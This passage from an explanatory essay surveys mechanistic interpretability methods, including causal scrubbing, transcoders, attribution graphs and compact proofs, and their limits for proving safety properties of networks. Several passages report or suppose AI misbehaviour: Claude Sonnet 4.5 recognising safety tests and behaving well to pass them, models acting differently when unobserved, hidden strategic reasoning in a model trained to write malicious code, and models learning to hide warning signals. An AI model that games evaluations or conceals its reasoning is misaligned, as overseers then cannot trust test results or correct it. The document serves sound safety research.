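Other interventions break it. If somebody sets both hidden units to 0.5, the network's output is 1, but D is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the small model gives 0. Swapping only h2 fails too, since it leaves the units at 0.7 and 0.3, where the network gives 1 and the small model 0.4. For any values the units can take, the gap between the two is

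(h1 + h2) − |h1 − h2| = 2 × min(h1, h2),

where min(h1, h2) is the smaller of the two. The gap is zero exactly when at least one unit is off, as it is on every real input. The small model is therefore faithful for hidden states that some input can produce and wrong for all the others. When Geiger and colleagues build an alignment for interchange interventions, they leave the translation undefined for states that no input produces, so setting both units to 0.5 would not count against the model.

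That exclusion is reasonable in a proof that y ≤ 1 for every input, but it would matter to an engineer who planned to edit the network, because the edit might create the excluded states.

Checking every swap is possible only for very small networks. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand that receives four shapes and decides whether the first two and the last two both match, or neither pair does. An obvious method is to compare the shapes in each pair and then compare the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. They used code to confirm that the network follows this method in every case. There are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens, which would give about 10^94 combinations of a base with one source.

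Researchers who study language models can therefore try only a sample of swaps, and they accept less than perfect agreement. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes their practical aim as approximate causal abstraction. Researchers also have to guess which small model and which alignment to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that they may miss real causal structure if they test the wrong guesses, and more than one guess may pass.

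### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduces a test that swaps many activations at once. The researcher states a hypothesis by drawing the network's computation as a graph, drawing a second, simpler graph, and marking which parts of the two correspond. The test then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right.

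In one example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that unit A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, unit B checks whether the second is, and the output depends on whether either check succeeds. The third number and a further unit, C, are supposed to be irrelevant. When the network runs on 5, 6 and 7, the test can take A's activation from a run on 8, 0 and 4, because the first number is greater than 3 in both. It can take C's activation from a run on any input. The test works back from the output to the inputs, picking replacements at random from those the hypothesis permits, and then compares the network's average performance with and without the replacements. If the hypothesis explains the behaviour, the average should barely change.

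Researchers often test whether part of a network matters by setting its activations to zero. Redwood Research objects that this may put the network into a state it never normally enters. Zeroing also tests a different claim, that deleting the part would make no difference. Replacing the part's activations with those from another input keeps them to values the part usually takes and removes only their connection to the current input.

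A good score is weaker evidence than causal abstraction would be. Geiger and colleagues observe that the procedure never intervenes on the simpler graph, so it cannot establish that interventions on the graph and the network have matching effects. Redwood Research acknowledges that some incorrect hypotheses will pass, and that a later argument may overturn an explanation, which never happens to a valid proof.

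The score is also an average over a dataset. Suppose the dataset for the two-unit network contains only inputs where x1 is at least as large as x2. Then h2 is always zero, swapping it changes nothing, and the hypothesis that h2 is irrelevant gets a perfect score. But when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, that hypothesis gives an output of 0, while the network's output is 1.

### What complete coverage would include

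Researchers have no standard definition of a complete causal explanation of a network. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), most studies evaluate their explanations in ad hoc ways and often don't state what the basic causal units are. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a valid explanation to trace an unbroken causal chain, but they find no generally accepted way to judge which of two explanations is better. Some plausible-looking explanations have turned out to be incomplete or to correspond to nothing in the network.

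A causal model can be complete in at least five respects:

- It is right about every input in the domain, including inputs that appear in no dataset.
- It accounts for every unit and connection in the network.
- It is right about every intervention that matters for the claim.
- It has no *error term*, meaning no part of the network's activity that it carries along unexplained.
- It covers long runs, in which the network's outputs affect its later inputs through tools, memory or other AI systems.

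A model with *complete coverage* has all five. The network's own wiring automatically has the first four, so complete coverage is valuable only if the model is also small or simple enough to use.

### Which kinds of coverage a proof needs

A proof needs every input in the domain but none outside it, so people can make the task easier by claiming less.

The interventions needed depend on the rule. For a rule about outputs, such as y ≤ 1, only interventions that set the inputs matter. For the rule about passing tests, the proof has to cover every setting of G on every input, including combinations that would never occur without intervention. For example, if a test-passing motive always accompanies certain questions, the proof must also cover those questions without the motive, because the intervention is meant to separate the two.

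A causal model of a whole network has to account for every component, but it doesn't have to explain each one, because a bound on a component's effect can be enough. Suppose the two-unit network had a third hidden unit whose function nobody knew, but whose weights guaranteed that it added between 0 and 0.01 to the output. Then y ≤ 1.01 would hold whatever the unit was for. A proof could treat the parts of a large network that nobody understood in the same way if their effects were all provably small. But if the bounds loosen from layer to layer, the provable bound on a part's effect may be very large even when the effect is small in practice.

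A safety proof also needs a limit on how large an explanation's error can be. Many current explanations rely on sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Geiger and colleagues note that this reconstruction is never perfect in practice. Their definition of approximate abstraction lets researchers measure the disagreement between an explanation and the network by its average or, as Beckers and colleagues proposed, by its maximum over all interventions. Proving that something never happens requires the maximum, but researchers usually report averages. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation on some inputs and a less exact one elsewhere.

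Long runs matter when the claim is about an agent. An agent that keeps notes repeats one step many times:

(action, new notes) = f(observation, old notes).

An agent's weights stay the same, but its behaviour on Friday may depend on a note it wrote on Monday. Some rules hold for a whole run if they hold at each step. If a proof shows that the model will not print a certain password at any step, whatever its notes contain, then it will not print the password in a run of any length. Other rules concern the run as a whole, such as a rule against assembling an attack from individually harmless steps. Proving that an agent follows such a rule requires variables for the notes, the tools and any other agents involved. These are outside the network, so the proof would need a world model even if people understood the weights perfectly.

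### Why a small remainder can matter

A slight change to the two-unit network shows how much an average can conceal. Add a third hidden unit

t = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.999)

and change the output to y = h1 + h2 + 2000t. The new unit stays off unless both inputs are almost exactly 1. If the inputs are random, it comes on about once in two million times, and on all other inputs the model y = |D| is still exactly right. The average error of that model is about 0.0000003. But when both inputs are 1, t is 0.001 and the output is 2, so the property y ≤ 1 is now false.

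The usual tests would probably not reveal this. A million random inputs would have about a 60% chance of never switching the unit on. Causal scrubbing would give a nearly perfect score to the hypothesis that t is irrelevant, because an activation taken from a random input is almost always zero. Interval bounds would reveal the danger, since they show that the unit can add as much as 2. Anyone who noticed the weight of 2,000 would also see it. In a large network, a chain of ordinary weights spread over many layers could have a similar effect, but nobody would notice the chain, and the bounds might be too loose to be informative.

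The behaviour people fear most from an advanced AI system may be rare in the same way. A system that does serious harm on one question in a million will do so a thousand times in a billion questions, yet an explanation that leaves those cases out is still right 99.9999% of the time. Behaviour that is rare in tests may also be common in use. A model that misbehaves only when there are no signs of a test would almost never do so during testing, but could do so on most inputs after release.

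## How much of a network present explanations account for

Researchers can name many of the quantities inside a large language model and trace some of its calculations, but their explanations are far from complete. They have several ways to measure how much remains unexplained, and the results depend heavily on what they count.

### Features and the error term

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called *superposition*, is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept corresponds to a combination of units. Suppose a layer has two units, and the activations (1, 0) stand for French, (0, 1) for computer code and (−1, −1) for a question. Each unit responds to two of the three concepts, so neither has a simple meaning. But anyone who knows the three combinations can work out which concepts are present,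 as long as no more than two are.

The sparse autoencoders that many explanations rely on are trained to find such combinations, called *features*. If x is the layer's list of activations, an autoencoder writes it as

x = b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fn·dn + e.

Each d is a fixed combination of units, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, b is a constant, and the error term e is the remainder. Training reduces the squared size of e while penalising the use of many features at once. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. If the two units have activations 2.1 and 0.3, the autoencoder might represent them as "French, strength 2" with an error of (0.1, 0.3).

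A *transcoder* is similar to an autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of redescribing the output. It therefore substitutes for the layer's calculation, which lets researchers follow how the features in one layer affect those in the next.

### How researchers score coverage

One common score is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared size of e) / (average squared distance of x from its mean).

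In the example, if the mean is zero, the squared size of the error is 0.1 and that of the activations is 4.5, so the explanation covers about 98% of the variance. This score depends on the size of a piece of activity, not on what it does. The hidden unit t that broke the property y ≤ 1 never exceeded 0.001, so it contributed almost nothing to the variance, but the network multiplied it by 2,000.

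The other common score measures how well the model still predicts text when researchers replace the real activations with the rebuilt ones. They usually compare the increase in prediction error with the increase caused by deleting the layer's activity altogether. Suppose the error is 3.0 for the original model, 8.0 with the activity deleted and 3.1 with the replacement. The replacement has then recovered 4.9 of the 5.0 points, or 98%. The score is this high partly because the comparison is with a badly damaged model, and the missing 2% could include the hardest things the model does.

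Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving scores like these. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team writes that a perfect score would be fantastic but seems highly unrealistic, and that it is unclear what a lower but non-zero error means.

Both scores are also averages. Suppose a replacement leaves 1% of the variance unexplained on ordinary tokens but explains none of it on one token in 10,000. If variance is equal across tokens, the average unexplained share rises from 1% to only about 1.01%. Training makes such gaps likely, because an autoencoder has a limited number of features and a feature for a very rare concept hardly reduces the average error. The scores are therefore least informative about unusual inputs, which a safety proof most needs to cover.

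### Anthropic's replacement model

Researchers at Anthropic have used transcoders to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model released in 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers carry information between tokens. The other layers, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), process each token's numbers separately.

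The method replaces all the MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If a(k) stands for the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and D(k→l) for the learned weights that carry them to layer l, then

replacement output at layer l = sum of D(k→l)·a(k) over all layers k up to l.

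The attention layers stay unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. In their test on a small 18-layer research model, a replacement with 10 million features chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the prompts. They used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement could be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

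The replacement looks much better than 50% when each layer is measured separately. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model, with 88 features active per token, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 235 of 30 million features active per token. But the errors build up because each layer of the replacement works on the imperfect output of the layers before it.

To study a single prompt more closely, the researchers add the replacement model's error back at every layer and token as a fixed number. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values in the original model, along with the scaling factors that keep the activations at a steady size. The replacement's output on that prompt then matches the original's exactly.

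Adding the error guarantees this match, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. If r is the rebuilt activity and x the real activity, then r + (x − r) = x, whatever r is. A transcoder whose features were always zero would match just as well, with all of the activity in the error term. The evidence has to come from how much of the activity the features account for and from interventions on the original model.

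### Attribution graphs

The researchers present the calculation on one prompt as an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs, and each connection is weighted by how much one node contributes to another. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program removes the less important parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

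*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". There is also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which shows that the model itself uses Texas as an intermediate step.

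Such successes are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they note that this is hard to quantify. Even their successful case studies, they say, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure of a quarter reflects their own judgement about prompts they chose, so it does not mean that researchers understand a quarter of the model.

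An error node has no incoming connections, so an explanation that reaches one stops there. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest started in error nodes. They could trace only 37% when they used a separate transcoder for each layer.

In some cases almost everything important is in the error nodes. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what triggered the refusal. They suggest the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. People who try to get round a model's safeguards write prompts like this on purpose.

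Freezing the attention patterns also prevents the graph from explaining why the model attends to particular words. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it does not show that the model drew on that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the option marked B but omits the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct.

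*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs four months later to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of features. This only partly closes the gap. OpenAI researchers who reviewed the work noted that it does not usually yield simple explanations, because the model spreads the relevant calculation over many attention heads.

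The standard graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can help explain an output. Claude has features that favour declining to answer, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. To explain why Claude made something up, researchers may have to explain why the features for declining were inactive.

The replacement may also reach the right activations by a different mechanism from the original's, so a smaller error term does not guarantee a faithful causal model. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature, the effects one layer later were similar in the replacement and the original, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training texts might have learned a different function from the original, and might fail on other inputs.

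### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, studies a much smaller part of a model's activity. It looks for the concepts that a model could put into words, and draws a comparison with a theory of the human brain. As Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains, people can describe and reason about a plan to go shopping, but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

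The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts. If h is the residual stream at the layer under study, the average is a matrix:

J = average of ∂(final residual stream)/∂h.

Combining J with the weights that turn the final layer into token scores gives one direction in the layer for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. The *J-space* is the part of the activity that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can account for.

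In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never explained more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations, after allowing for what random directions would explain. But it influenced the model's answers far more than this share suggests. Researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They replaced part of the model's internal representation of its choice with the matching part for an alternative, using either the part inside the J-space or the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of a typical concept's variance, but swapping it put the alternative among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

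Heavily suppressing the J-space cut the model's accuracy almost to zero on questions that need several reasoning steps it doesn't write out, but barely changed its scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. A method that covers 10% of the variance can therefore reveal most of what matters for one kind of task and almost nothing about another.

The 10% isn't directly comparable to the 21.7% error for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the transcoder is meant to reconstruct all the MLP outputs, while the Jacobian lens picks out one kind of content and ignores the rest. The lens identifies only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it lists them without showing how the model relates them to each other. Its readings are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know whether that reflects the model or the method. They also don't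 know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

These limits matter for safety because a harmful habit that training had reinforced strongly enough might run automatically, outside the J-space. In tests, the lens did expose strategic reasoning that the models had not stated, including words like "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. But the paper does not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

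### Models trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training continued. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit therefore has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many units.

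The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or *circuit*, that could still perform well with every other part fixed at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark is present, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

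Gao and colleagues tested their circuits in two ways:

- A circuit is *sufficient* if the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit stays fixed at its average.
- A circuit is *necessary* if the model fails when the researchers remove the circuit and leave everything else in place.

The circuits passed both tests, though only on the tasks for which the researchers had found them. The components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

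A second circuit allowed the researchers to predict a failure. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. If the threshold for two brackets were 0.1, for example, two opening brackets in ten tokens would give 0.2 and pass, but the same two in 100 tokens would give 0.02 and fail. The model does make this mistake on long lists, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a specific error from the explanation and then finding it is stronger evidence of understanding than a high coverage score.

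Explaining 20 tasks does not explain a whole network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) moves closer to whole-network coverage by examining whether each weight has its own explanation. In sparse models, including one of OpenAI's, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights did, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. When 999 in 1,000 weights are zero, this makes the explained share of all weights very high almost automatically, so the explained share of non-zero weights is more informative.

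Sparse models are more readable, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Making a sparse model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed makes it both more capable and more readable, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the leading models.

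Gao and colleagues have also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, along with networks called bridges that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's representation of an opening quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. These results are preliminary and concern a four-layer model. They suggest building sparse models for narrow but important subjects, such as deception, instead of for everything a leading model can do.

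### Partial or full understanding

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing full explanations. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped for them. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision probably dead. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes his team's move towards problems where the team can measure whether a method helps.

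Nanda's main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not provide a better one. The researchers were able to repair the test while understanding very little of the model.

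*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons to expect that full explanations will remain unattainable. The error in sparse autoencoders "shows no signs of going away". When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Models also increasingly rely on long chains of reasoning and calls to outside tools, and readable models show no sign of becoming efficient enough to compete.

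Nanda's team measures success by whether research solves tasks that track real safety problems. For instance, one group might train a model to have a hidden goal, and another group would try to discover it. The team would judge ambitious research by such tasks too, rather than by its approximation error. By this standard, an explanation could succeed while leaving most of the network unexplained. But solving the task can't establish that nothing was missed. For example, subtracting the direction only partly removed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, so the true rate of misbehaviour could have been higher than 8%.

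Leo Gao, first author of the OpenAI paper, defends the older aim in a personal post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal wrong assumptions that nobody thought to check. He also argues that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, and that future systems may differ greatly from current ones.

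Gao has no exact definition of full understanding, but he proposes two tests. One is to write down when each feature should be active, replace the real activations with ones predicted from those descriptions, and check that the model performs as well as before. The other is to apply causal scrubbing, or something stricter, to a circuit and check that performance doesn't drop. He says every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones. He points to progress since 2022, when a well-known explanation of one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units, though in models built for the purpose. His next goal is a fully interpretable GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

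One reader of the post objects that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which would again require understanding the whole model. Another reader defends Gao, arguing that partial methods use the warning signals they find to correct the model, which may teach it to hide those signals.

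The objection about human memory is weaker when the goal is a proof, because a program can store and check an explanation that nobody could remember. The objection about hidden structure applies to programs as much as to people. Gao's tests would not fully answer this second objection, because both measure average performance over a dataset, and a model could pass them while a rare failure remained unexplained.

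## Turning a causal explanation into a proof

A stricter test of an explanation is whether we can use it to prove a claim about the network on every input in its domain. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this test into a method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* and tried it on networks small enough to check completely.

### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

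The method uses a verifier program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returns a number b. A general mathematical argument establishes that, for any weights,

b ≤ the network's true accuracy,

where accuracy is the share of possible inputs that the network gets right. The full proof consists of this argument and a record of the program's run on one particular network. The record is by far the longer of the two, so researchers measure the length of a proof by how much computing the program does.

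Two verifiers need no explanation of the network. One always returns 0, which requires no computation and is a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy, but is useless. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, which requires the most computation. A good explanation makes it possible to prove a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation than checking every input. Researchers call such a proof *compact* and judge it by how tight its bound is and how much computation it needs.

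If the explanation leaves out part of the network, the verifier assumes that this part does whatever would reduce accuracy most. The lower bound b therefore holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may be too low to be useful. Causal scrubbing instead fills in the unexplained parts with random samples, which tests only whether they matter on average.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

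Gross and his colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. The 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check every one. The networks get 99.92% of them right on average.

Such a network has only three parts to explain:

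- The attention part determines how much the network draws on each of the four numbers.
- The output part determines how much each of those numbers adds to the score of each possible answer.
- The direct path lets the last number affect the scores without going through the attention head.

The network attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, while the direct path has very little effect. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the input contains 50 and 40, the 50 gets about 230,000 times as much attention as the 40, so the copying step can hardly go wrong. But if the input is one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only about 53% of the attention, so a small disturbance could change the answer.

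They then wrote 102 proof strategies, which use this explanation to different degrees. The first shortcut works because attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right on simpler inputs such as 50, 20, 20, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on 50, 20, 31, 7. The number of cases to check now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

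To shorten the proofs, the researchers considered only two numbers at a time and assumed the worst case for the rest. In the attention part, a number's score depends almost entirely on its size. The table of scores has 64 × 64 entries, but a single pattern, with one score for each number, is about 600 times stronger than the next strongest. A proof can use that pattern and bound the rest of the table. The researchers found no such simplification for the output part and had to calculate its whole table. For the direct path, they used the largest boost that any last number could give to a wrong answer.

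Treating the parts separately loses information in the same way that interval bounds do. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y plus something between 0 and 0.1, where y lies between 0 and 1. The lowest possible total is 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −1. If the verifier first moves the average of the second part, −y + 0.05, into the first, the y terms cancel and the bound becomes exact. This trick alone raised the accuracy that one short proof could guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

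The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Check pairs and assume the worst about the rest | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Also reduce attention to one score per number | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |
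| Also use a cheaper limit on the attention error | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The later shortcuts save little computation at this size but would save more with a larger vocabulary.

The advantage over checking every input grows quickly with input length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2^70 times as much computing as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The three-number strategy guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

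### How understanding affects a proof

The last column of the table measures how much a proof leaves unexplained, by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully if the explanation is right. Checking every input requires no assumptions, so it needs a score for each of 64 answers on each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. Proofs that left less unexplained were generally shorter. The researchers also had trouble shortening the proof where they lacked an explanation. They did not know how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions, which is partly why they had to calculate the whole output table.

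More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Proofs that relied on the single pattern gave tighter bounds for networks whose attention scores fit it better, even though the proofs were equally long. The relationship was moderate. In the proof strategy where it was clearest, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

Comparing all the strategies at once gives the opposite impression, because the proofs that used the most understanding had some of the loosest bounds, but those proofs also used the least computation. An explanation that compresses a network loses detail unless the network is as simple as the explanation, and the verifier has to use a worst-case bound for whatever is lost.

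### Small errors that add up

Gross and his colleagues call the main obstacle *compounding structureless errors*. Even a good explanation leaves many small remainders that look like noise. Suppose 1,000 unexplained terms each add between −0.01 and 0.01 to an answer's score. If nobody knows how they are related, a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which gives a total of

1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

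If each term is 0.01 in size and its sign is random and independent of the others, the total is typically about

√1,000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.3.

A correct answer that leads by 1 is typically safe, but the proof cannot certify it. The proof also cannot assume that the signs are random, because the weights come from training, which might have made the signs align on some inputs.

The problem was already serious in a network with one layer, where the table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. When the researchers simplified the finished table, the remainder was small and the proof worked. The bound became useless when they simplified the matrices separately and combined the worst cases. The remainder could actually change the gap between two attention scores by about 1.8, but the bound was about 97. Multiplying the matrices out would give a good bound, but a compact proof is meant to avoid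 that work.

They suspect that in many networks there is no short reason why small errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability would not be enough to give a short proof that a network works, even if the network is reliable and researchers understand every part of it that has an understandable purpose. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones, which would give an estimate instead of a guarantee.

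### Proofs for other small networks

The method has settled one disagreement about what a network does. The network's task was to combine two reorderings of five objects. The 120 possible reorderings form what mathematicians call a group, so carrying out one after another always gives a reordering in the same set. Two earlier teams had studied networks trained on this task and published conflicting explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed a third explanation, which combines observations from both, and tested it on 100 networks with one hidden layer.

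Their verifier works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads every wrong answer in the idealised network. Because of the symmetry in the explanation, running that network once settles this for all 14,400 pairs of inputs.
3. It calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
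4. It certifies each pair for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

For example, if the right answer leads by 5 and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. When the researchers inspected the networks with no guarantee, they found that many did not fit the explanation, for example because some of the units it requires were missing. Without the failed proofs, they might not have noticed these gaps in their understanding.

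One of the earlier explanations says that each unit responds in the same way to whole families of reorderings. A proof based on it gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. The explanation had seemed to pass tests in which its proponents intervened on the network, but when Wu and his colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit, the results pointed in the same direction. The proof was therefore the more demanding test here. Still, a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because someone has to turn the explanation into a verifier by hand, and the verifier may not make full use of it. The earlier explanation was partly right even though its bound was 0%.

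The explanation and proof for the four-number task did not have to cover an MLP, which is harder to compress than attention. The ReLU in an MLP prevents a stack of layers from reducing to a single weighted sum, so each layer needs its own explanation.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found such an explanation for a small transformer that adds two numbers on a clock with 59 hours. They fixed its attention in advance, so the MLP does most of the work. For an input pair a and b and a possible answer c, they showed that the layer's units together approximate an area under a curve:

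∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and k is one of a few frequencies the network learned. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each hidden unit supplies one thin rectangle of the area, as in the usual schoolbook method for estimating an integral.

This explanation makes a short proof possible because the error of such an estimate depends only on the rectangles' widths and how steep the curve can be. A verifier can get the widths from the weights without trying any of the 3,481 input pairs. Yip and his colleagues obtained limits on the MLP's error that were smaller than the quantity it computes. These limits meet only a modest standard and do not guarantee the whole network's accuracy, but earlier work on these networks had treated the MLP as a black box.

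All of these explanations took skilled people a long time to find, for one simple task. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi listed a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*. Researchers would adjust the network until it fits the explanation, rather than improving the explanation.

### Attempts on larger networks

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the activations of many layers at once with a single list of features. The paper gives a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof about the network it was trained on. The recipe limits the error at each layer by

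error at layer l ≤ K × (error at layer l − 1) + new error at layer l,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10,000 after twenty.

The researchers studied a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. They report meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer but could not obtain one for the full model. Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same unit, and the ReLU makes their joint effect different from the sum of their separate effects. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature activity at a typical unit. Penalising such overlaps in training raised this share to 80% and the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%. A proof could then ignore more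 combinations of features, but the remaining errors are still too large for a meaningful bound on the full model.

Normalisation causes a different difficulty. Most transformers repeatedly rescale their activations by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the activations are. If a verifier has only a range around the mean for each activation, it cannot rule out that they all equal the mean. It must then allow for a standard deviation of almost zero, and dividing by that could give an enormous result. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) describes this effect and avoids it by leaving out the division.

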